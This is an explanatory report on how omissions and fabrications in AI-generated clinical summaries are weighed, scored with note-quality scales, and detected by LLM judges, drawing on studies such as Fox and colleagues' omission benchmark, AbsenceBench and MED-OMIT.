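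Shebl and colleagues also found that the teams who carry out these analyses can overlook omissions. In 2009, two hospital teams in England listed what could go wrong when staff used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Neither team listed omitted doses, although these accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years, more than any other type. A senior doctor who reviewed the lists said they had missed other important failures, including failure to check for allergies.

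### The case for giving false statements more weight

One reason to give false statements more weight is that they can spread. Clinicians often build a new note from an old one. Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive hospital notes. An invented aspirin allergy could therefore reappear in later notes, while an omitted allergy usually remains in the earlier record, where somebody may still find it.

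This argument is strongest when the summary becomes part of the patient's record, as a discharge summary does, and weaker when a doctor reads the summary before an appointment and never saves it. Omissions can also spread. If each clinician relies mainly on the previous summary, a fact omitted once may not reappear, even though it is still in the chart.

A false statement can also stop the reader from looking further. If the summary for the man with pneumonia leaves out apixaban, his irregular heartbeat may still prompt a doctor to ask about it. The same doctor would have no reason to ask after reading the false statement "apixaban restarted on Wednesday". Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about reversals, such as a note recording the opposite of what the patient said, because readers who weren't at the consultation may not be able to tell which version is true.

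Trust is harder to include in the calculation. A doctor who finds an invented operation in one summary may stop believing the rest, and the tool is of little use if nobody believes it. But some loss of trust could make readers check more carefully and catch more errors of both kinds. Fabrications also damage trust only when people discover them, while the direct harm to patients comes mostly from fabrications that go unnoticed.

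### The case for giving omissions more weight

Omissions may deserve more weight because they usually leave no sign that anything is wrong. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

An omission can do as much harm as a false statement. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the wider field, gives the example of a missing contraindication, which is a reason not to give a patient a particular treatment. A doctor who doesn't know about it may give the treatment, just as if the summary had falsely said it was safe. The review classifies serious omissions as a type of hallucination, so a reported "hallucination rate" could include them.

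The formula already counts frequency separately, so the frequency of omissions is not a reason to give each one more weight. It does affect which problem a hospital should tackle first. Kahl and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the larger threat in chart summaries, based on how often physicians mentioned them. They don't claim that a typical omission is worse than a typical hallucination.

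Omissions and fabrications don't need different severity weights just because they are different kinds of error. If both would lead the next doctor to withhold the same drug for the same time, they should get the same severity. Differences in how easily people notice them belong in the last factor of the formula, the chance that nobody catches the error. An evaluator who also gives fabrications a higher severity because they are hard to spot counts the same problem twice.

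### Omission bias

Raters may find it difficult to give equal harms equal scores because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than the same harm from a failure to act. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people stories that differed in whether someone acted or failed to act, but had the same intentions, motives and consequences.

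In one story, a tennis player named John wants his opponent to fall ill before their match and knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. Across the stories, people often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, or as a less bad decision, than the harmful action. Those who did so also tended to think omissions don't cause outcomes.

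The finding has held up well. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, found the same effect. Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* reported separate experiments in which people always judged an act that led to the worse of two outcomes more harshly than an omission that did. The difference shrank or reversed when the act or omission led to the better outcome.

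A clinician reviewing summaries could make a similar judgement. If a fabricated allergy leads a doctor to withhold aspirin, the false sentence looks like the cause. If a summary leaves out apixaban and the patient has a stroke, the reviewer may blame the irregular heartbeat or the doctor who didn't check the chart. The reviewer would then give the omission a low severity score even though the patient was seriously harmed.

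Nobody appears to have tested directly for this bias in people who rate AI summaries. Participants in the experiments judged the morality of people's choices, whereas raters using a severity scale judge what could happen to a patient. The physician who scored the San Francisco summaries gave omissions a higher average severity than fabrications, so any bias there wasn't strong enough to make omissions score lower.

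Researchers could test for omission bias with matched pairs of summaries. One group of clinicians would rate a summary that omits the plan to restart apixaban, and another would rate one that falsely says the doctors have stopped it for good. Both groups would assume that nobody corrects the error and that the patient goes without the drug for the same time. If the second group gave higher severity scores, omission bias would be a likely explanation. Raters could avoid much of this bias by grading only the consequence, "no apixaban for two weeks", without knowing which kind of error caused it.

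### Why not write a longer summary?

Including more facts in a summary reduces omissions but can increase the number of false statements. The notes in Asgari's study averaged 29 sentences and 0.19 major commission errors. If the error rate per sentence stayed the same, notes twice as long would average about 0.37.

Asking a model to be thorough can also make its writing less reliable. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models the records of patients with a cancer of the upper throat and varied how detailed the request was. Every model made worse clinical decisions when the request was broad. A detailed checklist improved decisions but also led to more claims that the record didn't support and less compliance with safety requirements. A checklist may encourage a model to write something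 under every item, even when the record contains nothing relevant. The models were asked to make decisions rather than summarize records, so the effect could differ in size for handoffs.

Readers may also overlook facts in a long summary. Suppose the next doctor needs 20 facts. A short summary contains 16, and the doctor takes in 90% of them, or about 14. A long summary contains 19, but a hurried doctor takes in only 60%, or about 11. The doctor learns less from the long summary even though it omits fewer facts. With enough time to take in 95% of the long summary, the doctor would learn about 18 facts, more than from the short one.

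Wu and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write plans for patients, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI help but often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had given them. If they had included everything the AI suggested, their plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or the AI's. These omissions don't prove that the physicians overlooked the suggestions, because they may have disagreed with some or thought them unnecessary.

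Some omissions would remain however long the summary was. According to epocrates, many of the missing items in Stanford's pilot concerned events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology data stored outside the clinical notes. The model had no access to either. Updating the draft more often and drawing on more data sources could help without making the summary much longer.

### How the weights depend on the reader

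Asgari and colleagues point out that the best omission rate depends on the context and on who receives the note. The table below applies their error counts to four readers of the same summaries. The detection rates are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Reader | Omissions caught | Commission errors caught | Major omissions left per 100 notes | Major commission errors left per 100 notes | Break-even ratio |
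|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing doctor, checking from memory | 60% | 50% | 25 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Incoming doctor with one minute and no time to open the chart | 5% | 15% | 60 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Incoming doctor with ten minutes and a link from each statement to the chart | 20% | 80% | 51 | 4 | 13.6 |
| Incoming doctor with half an hour to read the chart | 60% | 80% | 25 | 4 | 6.8 |

Links mostly help the doctor catch false statements. Each remaining false statement would have to be 13.6 times as harmful as a remaining omission for the two kinds of error to do equal total harm. A hospital with good links and readers who use them should therefore probably put more of its effort into preventing omissions. A doctor with half an hour to read the chart also finds many of the missing facts, which halves the ratio.

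A doctor with one minute to read the summary catches few omissions or fabrications, so nearly all of them reach the patient. For this doctor, it would be more useful to start the summary with the few facts that are most dangerous to get wrong, such as allergies, resuscitation status and drugs to restart. Links or a longer summary would not help much.

A family doctor may have more time than a ward doctor but no access to the hospital's chart. For the ward doctor, "blood thinner paused, see pharmacist's note" may be enough, because they can open the note. The family doctor needs the drug's name, the reason for the pause and the date it restarted, even if that makes the discharge summary longer.

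## What do note-quality scores say about missing facts?

Researchers often have clinicians rate a whole AI summary for qualities such as accuracy and organization, then add up the ratings. They seldom weigh each error separately, so a dangerous omission may lower the total by only a point or two, and higher ratings for style can offset the loss.

### PDQI-9

The standard scale for clinical notes is PDQI-9, the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which dates from a decade before hospitals had language models. Raters score each item from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45. They judge whether the note is accurate, thorough, up-to-date and internally consistent, whether it is organized, succinct and comprehensible, and whether it is useful and synthesized. "Synthesized" means that the note reflects an understanding of the patient and an ability to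 plan their care.

Omissions mainly affect the "thorough" score. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* defines a thorough note as one that is complete and documents all the issues of importance to the patient. The rater decides which issues are important. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* points out that the scale wasn't built to check whether a note contains particular parts, such as the reason for admission.

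Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, had 31 physicians rate admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Reliability between raters was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83 out of a maximum of 1. The correlation between total scores and physicians' single ratings of their general impression ranged from −0.68 to 0.86 across notes, though the totals did separate the best note from the worst. The study did not test whether a good note would score lower if it left out a vital drug.

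Many studies of AI notes use modified versions of the PDQI. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* drops "up-to-date" and adds "free from hallucination" and "free from bias". An invented drug can therefore lower the scores on both "accurate" and "free from hallucination", while "thorough" is the only item that specifically covers an omitted drug. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* uses eight items and redefines "synthesized". Total scores from different versions aren't comparable, even when they are all called PDQI scores.

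### PDSQI-9

Croxford and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, adapted the scale for AI summaries. Their version, PDSQI-9, drops "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" and adds two items, one for citations to the source notes and one for stigmatizing language. It also describes what earns each score. The descriptions for "thorough" and "accurate" are roughly as follows:

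| Score | Thorough | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No omissions | Every statement can be traced to the notes |
| 4 | Some potentially pertinent omissions | A statement doesn't quite match its source or timing but is still factual |
| 3 | One pertinent omission | A statement is in the wrong context or wrongly specific |
| 2 | One pertinent omission and several potentially pertinent ones | One major falsification or fabrication |
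| 1 | More than one pertinent omission | Several major falsifications or fabrications |

An omission is "pertinent" if it could directly affect a decision about the patient's care, and "potentially pertinent" if the missing fact would only be useful to know. For example, if a specialist asked the family doctor to arrange a bone density scan, leaving that request out of the summary is a pertinent omission. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, leaving it out is only potentially pertinent.

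This is an improvement, because raters have to look for omissions and judge whether they matter. But the scale doesn't account for the severity or number of pertinent omissions. A summary loses two points whether it leaves out the request for a bone density scan or the plan to restart a blood thinner, and a summary with two pertinent omissions gets the same score as one with six. The rubric also deducts three points for a major fabrication but two for a pertinent omission, and Croxford and colleagues don't base that difference on an estimate of harm.

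The researchers tested PDSQI-9 on notes from 200 patients at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics in 2023. GPT-4o summarized half the cases, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, summarized the rest. They told the smaller models to make mistakes and gave GPT-4o a random mix of good and bad instructions. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations. The scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst came from weak models told to make mistakes.

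Reliability was 0.867 overall and 0.793 for "thorough". Both figures are for the average of several raters' scores. With five raters, 0.793 implies a reliability of only about 0.43 for a single rater (0.793 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.793)). The same calculation gives 0.67 for "succinct". Physicians agree more about whether a summary is brief than about whether something important is missing. A hospital that relies on one rater per summary will get a rather noisy measure of omissions.

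The scores for "thorough" also fell as the source notes got longer, and the raters disagreed more. The notes for a typical patient came to about 3,000 words. Croxford and colleagues cite research showing that one in five patients arrives at hospital with a chart as long as *Moby-Dick* (206,000 words), which is nearly 70 times as much to check.

### How a missing drug can leave the total unchanged

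Suppose a physician uses PDQI-9 to rate two summaries for the man with pneumonia. One explains why his doctors paused apixaban and when to restart it. The other leaves this out but is otherwise identical. The scores in this example are invented.

| Item | With apixaban | Without apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | 4 | 4 |
| Accurate | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough | 5 | 4 |
| Useful | 4 | 4 |
| Organized | 4 | 4 |
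| Comprehensible | 5 | 5 |
| Succinct | 3 | 4 |
| Synthesized | 4 | 4 |
| Internally consistent | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **39** | **39** |

The second summary loses a point for thoroughness and gains one for being shorter. A stricter physician might take off more for the missing drug and also lower the "useful" score. But a physician who didn't notice the omission would take off nothing, so the more dangerous summary would score 40 and the other 39.

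Adding or averaging the item scores assumes that a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another. That may be reasonable for "organized" and "succinct", but a clear layout doesn't make up for leaving out a fact needed to prevent a stroke. A summary with the lowest possible score for thoroughness and full marks on the other eight items would still total 41 out of 45. In Croxford and colleagues' analysis, "organized", "succinct", "cited" and "useful" tended to rise and fall together, while "thorough" mostly varied separately, which is another reason to keep the items apart.

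Scores offset each other in a similar way at a Dutch university hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025. Epic's tool, running GPT-4o, wrote one summary in each pair and a physician wrote the other. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which.

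| | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14 | 14 |
| Trusted by both raters | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Rejected by both raters | 3.1% | 0% |

The AI and physician summaries are equally good by total score. But when asked whether they would trust a summary for routine clinical use, both raters said no to nine of the AI summaries and to none of the physicians'. Of the twenty AI summaries that scored 2 or less for completeness, nine lacked the management plan and five lacked medication details.

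The raters didn't have the patients' full records, so they could easily have overlooked a fact that was missing from both versions. For the same reason, their report of no hallucinations is weak evidence that there were none. Style may also explain some of the difference in trust, since clinicians can often recognize AI writing.

Giving important items more weight helps less than one might expect. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) weighted 12 items by how relevant readers of discharge summaries considered them and how far those readers agreed. Medication makes up 8.2% of the maximum score, and spelling and grammar 7.5%. A summary that scored zero for medication could still get nearly 92%. When five physicians tried the scale on 20 German discharge summaries, weighted and unweighted totals were almost perfectly correlated (0.975).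 Scores were highest for language and lowest for medical content.

### Veto rules and separate safety scores

A veto rule prevents this kind of offsetting. Before anyone reads the summary, clinicians list the facts that a safe handoff of this patient must include, called must-carry facts. A summary that omits any of them fails, whatever its total score. In the example above, the version without apixaban would fail and the other would pass.

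The list of must-carry facts has to be short. If a tool had a 99% chance of including each of 20 facts, and the chances were independent, 18% of its summaries would omit at least one and fail. That may be the right result if all 20 facts are vital, but not if some are only useful background. Under a veto, a summary fails whether it omits one fact or five, so evaluators should still report how many were missing.

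The other solution is to score safety separately and never add it to the other scores, as Hartman and colleagues did for emergency handoffs. A separate score can reflect degrees of danger and doesn't require a list for every patient. But a rater who overlooks the missing apixaban will give the summary a good safety score too.

### Comparing a summary with a reference note

Overlap metrics such as ROUGE count the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference note, usually written by a clinician, so they need no raters. If the reference leaves out apixaban, a summary isn't penalized for leaving it out too, and may score lower for including it because of the extra words. Even if the reference contains the five-word instruction "restart apixaban on Thursday evening", leaving it out of a 200-word summary barely changes the overlap.

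Reference notes are often incomplete. Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) found this in *CareTransition-Audit* when they had AI models check a public set of discharge summaries against a 46-question list. Overlap scores can also rank notes in the opposite order from physicians, as they did in Hartman and colleagues' study.

### Parents and physicians at Stanford's children's hospital

Ratings also depend on what the rater can judge. Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, asked parents and physicians to rate AI summaries from Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford. GPT-4o mini summarized two consecutive daily notes for each of 50 patients in the heart intensive care unit, in six to eight sentences of plain language meant for families. Two of the eight pediatric cardiologists and two of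 the ten parents of heart patients rated each summary from 1 to 4, with the original notes beside it.

| Quality | Parents | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.25 to 3.36 on three questions | 2.97 |
| Readability | 3.36 | Not asked |
| Accuracy | Not asked | 3.19 |
| Completeness | Not asked | 3.04 |
| No need for revision | Not asked | 2.96 |
| Clinical alignment | Not asked | 2.90 |

Parents found the summaries more helpful than the physicians thought a family would (p = 0.007), but only by about 0.3 points, and the analysis didn't account for each person rating several summaries. Parents also found the summaries easy to read, although they were written at a tenth-grade level rather than the sixth- to eighth-grade level specified in the prompt. According to the paper, physicians judged accuracy less favorably than parents did, but it includes no accuracy ratings from parents.

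Han and colleagues conclude that evaluations without parents may underestimate the value of such summaries to families. That is a fair point about helpfulness, but the parents' scores are not evidence that the summaries were complete. None of the parents had medical training, so even with the notes they would have struggled to recognize a missing fact as important. Clinicians receiving a handoff have the training but often lack the time to read the record. They can judge whether a summary is clear and seems useful, but someone who knows the record has to judge whether it is complete.

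### Do quality scores track harm?

The most direct evidence comes from *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025). Between August 2024 and January 2025, the researchers played recordings of eight simulated consultations to seven commercial AI scribes, which produced 56 notes. One doctor rated each note on a ten-item version of PDQI. Separately, four doctors graded the severity of every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Each note's "Impact Score" was the sum of these grades.

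They also calculated a second version of the score that gives serious errors far more weight. An error with an average grade of *w* adds *e*<sup>*w*</sup> − *e*, where *e* is about 2.718. A negligible error (grade 2) adds 4.67 and a fatal one adds 146, so about 31 negligible errors equal one fatal error, compared with two and a half in the simple version.

The PDQI totals correlated only weakly with the Impact Scores. The "accuracy" item alone correlated with them more strongly, which suggests that the other items made the total a weaker measure of harm. But omissions made up 84% of all errors and 60% of those with a severity of 4 or more, so a hospital that looked only at "accuracy" could miss many of the serious errors.

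Quality and safety may still be related despite the weak correlation. A single doctor's PDQI ratings are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. Five of the seven products also had median totals of at least 45.5 out of 50, which left little room for a safer product to score higher. No real patients were involved, so the Impact Score measures what doctors think an error could do.

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) also found that readability was largely independent of clinical quality. But helpfulness ratings rose with completeness and factual correctness, so a general rating can reflect content. Longer summaries tended to be more complete and more helpful, but they were no more faithful to the record.

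Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe, argues that PDQI-9 is the wrong tool for AI notes. Suki's researchers studied 84 pairs of notes and found that reviewers disagreed even about what counts as a hallucination, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*. The researchers want evaluators to check notes sentence by sentence. Suki is exploring its own rubric, so it has an interest in replacing PDQI-9.

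### What the scores are good for

Quality scores can detect large gaps between notes. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* describes a study in which blinded raters used a modified PDQI-9 to compare notes from five clinical cases. Human notes scored higher in every case. For a patient with acute low back pain, they scored 43.8 out of 50, while the AI notes scored 20.3. The AI notes did worst on "thorough", trailing by 1.23 points. That result would be important to someone choosing between products, but they could see it only if the study reported item scores as well as the total.

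The scores also take fairly little effort to collect. Physicians in Croxford and colleagues' study needed about 10 minutes per summary, including the time to read the notes, and junior physicians gave much the same scores as senior ones. The same form works for a skin rash or a stroke, whereas someone has to draw up a new list of the facts a summary must include for each patient. With several raters per summary, the average scores are reliable enough to show whether a new version of a tool has become wordier or harder to follow.

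Readability matters for safety too, because a clinician with one minute to read a summary can miss a fact that is in it. One of the scribes in Draper and colleagues' study wrote a note about a patient with a rash, which the doctor suspected was a side effect of apixaban. The note covered the rash separately from the irregular heartbeat that the apixaban was treating, and repeated the medication plan several times. The doctor who rated the note gave it 1 out of 5 for organization, though a checker looking only for missing or false facts might have passed it.

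## Can software detect that a critical fact is missing?

Clinicians miss many of the errors in AI drafts and have little time to look for them. The usual automated alternative to clinician review is an LLM judge, a language model that compares the summary with the source record and flags problems. In August 2026, alongside their study of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues published a test of whether these judges notice missing facts. Judges that were good at detecting false statements did little better than chance when a fact was missing, although asking the question differently helped.

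The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They have released the test notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the result.

### Making sure a fact is missing

To test a judge, researchers need notes known to lack a particular fact. They could look for these by comparing AI notes with notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations. To check whether clinicians' notes are reliable enough for this, Fox and colleagues audited 98 of them from two public collections, PriMock57 (British primary care consultations with actors as patients) and ACI-Bench (simulated American appointments). All 98 contained at least one material error or omission when compared with the transcript. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Some notes recorded a suspicion as a diagnosis. For example, "I think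 you've got a little contusion" became a definite contusion.

The 100% figure partly reflects a strict standard, because a concise note can properly leave out much of a conversation. A more lenient standard could have produced a much lower figure, as in the researchers' scribe study. Still, if even a few of the discrepancies in each note are real, the notes are a poor reference for grading AI notes. An AI note could lose marks for including an allergy that the clinician forgot to write down.

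Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcripts instead:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and quoted the words that supported each fact.
2. Three more AI checks looked for unsupported facts, trivia and information from outside the transcript.
3. The researchers used the list to correct the existing note, which gave them a "clean" version.
4. They removed one fact from a copy of the clean note, and a panel of models checked that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

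For 27 consultations whose human authors had already written down the facts, the list-making recovered 646 of 650. Removing a fact was harder. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of one, 55 failed the panel's check, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, so the researchers also made notes in which a fragment or full restatement of the removed fact remained elsewhere.

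The main test had 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement, each paired with its clean version. One omitted fact was an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

### What the judges detected

Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, which differed in three ways. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It gave either one answer or eight, which the researchers then combined.

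They measured how often a judge ranked the flawed note below its clean version, counting a tie as half a success:

**discrimination = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × P(tie)**

Across the eight judge designs, discrimination (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.79 to 0.94 for commission errors and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The simplest judge, which gave a single yes-or-no answer about whether the transcript supported the note, scored 0.88 for commission errors and exactly 0.50 for omissions. Its instructions implied that it should ignore omissions, but even the best design, which was also instructed to look for missing information, reached only 0.63 for them.

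A hospital would do worse than these figures suggest because it has only one version of each note, with no clean version to compare it with. Yes-or-no judges instructed to look for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

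All eight designs used one GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off to keep costs down. The researchers also ran two of the designs on a Gemini model whose reasoning couldn't be turned off completely. In those runs, discrimination was at least 0.95 for commission errors but only 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. The better of these two judges flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and fewer than 4% of clean ones. So some models can be useful with a simple prompt, though they are still much better at detecting false statements than omissions.

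The commission result has support from outside the study, since the best design scored 0.83 on MEDEC, a public set of clinical texts with physician-labeled errors. Nothing similar exists for omissions. Fox and colleagues say the main open question about their benchmark is whether the facts they removed are the ones independent clinicians would call omissions.

### Why a gap is hard to find

A judge can check a suspicious statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to check, so a judge asked "Is anything missing?" has no place to start looking.

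Language models also struggle to identify missing text when the task requires no judgement about importance. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A short program could solve the task perfectly. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, a measure that rewards finding the missing lines and penalizes wrong answers.

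Finding added text was much easier. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5%. With code, they scored at least 86.2%. On average, their scores were 56.9% lower when they had to find missing lines instead. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern when a handoff omits a single drug.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate pieces of text to each other. Attention can link a sentence in the copy to the same sentence in the original, but a deleted sentence has no counterpart in the copy. To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%, and other models also improved considerably.

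This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a person too. Markers aren't a practical remedy, since anyone who knew where to put one in a clinical note would already have found the omission. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on these documents, but the similar pattern in Fox and colleagues' clinical notes suggests that the problem persists.

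### Remedies that didn't work

Most of the obvious remedies changed how many notes the judges flagged without making the flags more reliable. Telling a judge to check for completeness raised both detection and false alarms. Asking for a score instead of a verdict lowered both. Asking the judge eight times improved discrimination by about 0.04 on average.

The judge that Composo uses in its own product was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% with the line deleted to 25.6%, with no increase in false alarms. This was the only wording change that clearly helped, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes, more than the 10% that Fox and colleagues considered usable.

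They also used GEPA, a program that rewrites a judge's prompt based on the judge's mistakes. In the final search, the new prompt for the best of the eight designs improved discrimination by only 0.004 on 47 consultations withheld from the program.

That search may have failed because every candidate prompt ran with reasoning turned off. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list all the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which a model can't do well if it has to answer almost immediately. When the researchers let the judge reason, this prompt became the most sensitive of their usable methods.

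### Asking about one fact at a time

The other successful method follows the same idea in separate steps. For the consultation with the clindamycin allergy, it would work like this:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists about 39 facts. One is "the patient is allergic to clindamycin".
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the rest. It grades the allergy as critical.
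3. For each fact, a judge answers a narrow question, such as "Does the note record that the patient is allergic to clindamycin?"
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the third step, the judge checks for omissions through a series of lookups. The question mentions the allergy, so the judge no longer has to identify it unprompted.

In an experiment on the 47 held-out consultations, the ordinary judge's discrimination for omissions was 0.57. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, and asking for a separate answer about each fact raised it to 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from the separate answers. Reasoning also helped, but a judge with the list and plenty of room to reason reached only 0.70 when it had to give one overall score.

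The fourth step matters because averaging the answers would hide the omission, as a total quality score can. If one fact out of 38 is missing, the share of facts present falls by less than 3 percentage points. On the held-out notes, flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% for flagging a low average, with the same false-alarm rate and the same answers from the judge.

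The table compares the methods on the full test set. The last two columns apply each method's rates to 1,000 notes, assuming that 200 have an omission.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Correct flags per 1,000 notes | False alarms per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, eight yes-or-no answers | 42.3% | 32.1% | 85 | 257 |
| Ordinary judge, eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | 17 | 52 |
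| Separate steps, flag any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 49 | 22 |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 74 | 50 |

The single prompt finds more omissions than the separate steps and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents. But it outputs only a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag, so the clinician has to reread the whole transcript to find out what is wrong. The separate steps identify the missing fact, which the clinician can look up in seconds.

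The separate-steps method might do well only because it resembles the way the researchers made the test, since both begin with a model listing the facts in a transcript. Fox and colleagues tried a cruder version with different prompts and a different model making the list, and its discrimination was about the same (0.80). They also gave a physician ten notes on which the separate-steps method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the separate-steps method every time. However, the physician was one of the authors, and the researchers chose the ten disagreements, so they are not a random sample of notes.

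Checking facts one at a time and averaging the results was poor at detecting commission errors (discrimination of 0.66), because a fabricated drug doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital using this method would need another judge to look for false statements. The single prompt detected both omissions and commission errors, with a discrimination of 0.98 for the latter.

### Omissions that still escape

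Even these methods miss most omissions. The single prompt caught 58.9% of the critical ones and the separate steps caught 39.7%.

Both methods almost always failed to flag the omission when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The separate-steps method flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. In 55 of the 61 such notes in the whole collection, the restatement was under a different heading from the text the researchers removed. For example, a clindamycin allergy might be missing under "Allergies" but appear in the explanation for the choice of antibiotic.

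The fact is still in the note, so arguably it hasn't been omitted and a judge is right not to flag it. But a nurse who checks only the allergy section will miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the problem as a misplaced fact.

Real notes were also harder to judge than the test notes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from their scribe study, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the earlier review had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed, since ordinary notes leave out more than the carefully completed test notes. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt's rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. The researchers chose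 that threshold using the same 261 notes, so it might do worse on new ones.

In 34 of the 45 cases where the separate steps flagged a real note with a confirmed omission, they identified the same omission that reviewers had confirmed, according to an automatic comparison of the wording. The severity grades were less dependable. The physician author reviewed ten of the facts that had triggered flags and at first graded only one as critical, then six after rechecking the context, though all ten were clinically important. A hospital that wanted alerts only for dangerous omissions would have to adjust the grading.

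### MED-OMIT

Before Fox and colleagues' study, *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) also listed facts and checked each one, to measure omissions in summaries of what patients tell their doctors. It proposed deciding which omissions matter by whether the missing fact would affect the diagnosis.

GPT-4 first uses the conversation to write a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. It then lists the facts and identifies those missing from the summary. A missing fact gets an importance score of 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. In one example about a woman with fatigue, her low hemoglobin level scored 1, her slightly reduced heart function scored 0.5 and a trip to Vermont scored 0.1.

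A fact that seems trivial can still be the only clue to a rare disease. GPT-4 therefore groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis through the same bodily process. A fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*. If fever, chills and a headache all suggest inflammation, each scores ⅓, because a doctor who reads about two of them loses little by not hearing about the third. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1. Each omitted fact counts for whichever of its scores is highest, and the summary's total is:

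**omission score = sum, over all omitted facts, of the larger of importance and uniqueness**

Three doctors checked the results on 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The second figure probably overstates the agreement, because the doctors' form already had GPT-4's importance grades filled in and they only had to change the ones they disagreed with.

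Weighing facts by their value for diagnosis suits the start of an appointment better than a handoff. For the 74-year-old man with pneumonia, the plan to restart apixaban is almost no help in identifying his illness, so it could score as low as the trip to Vermont. A "do not resuscitate" order might score just as low. A version for handoffs would have to weigh each fact by how much its omission would change the next team's actions rather than their diagnosis.

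### EmbedKDECheck

EmbedKDECheck, from 2025, compares texts without asking a model to list facts. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software converts pieces of the source and the summary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The software then uses kernel density estimation, a statistical method, to find areas that contain source text but that the summary doesn't cover.

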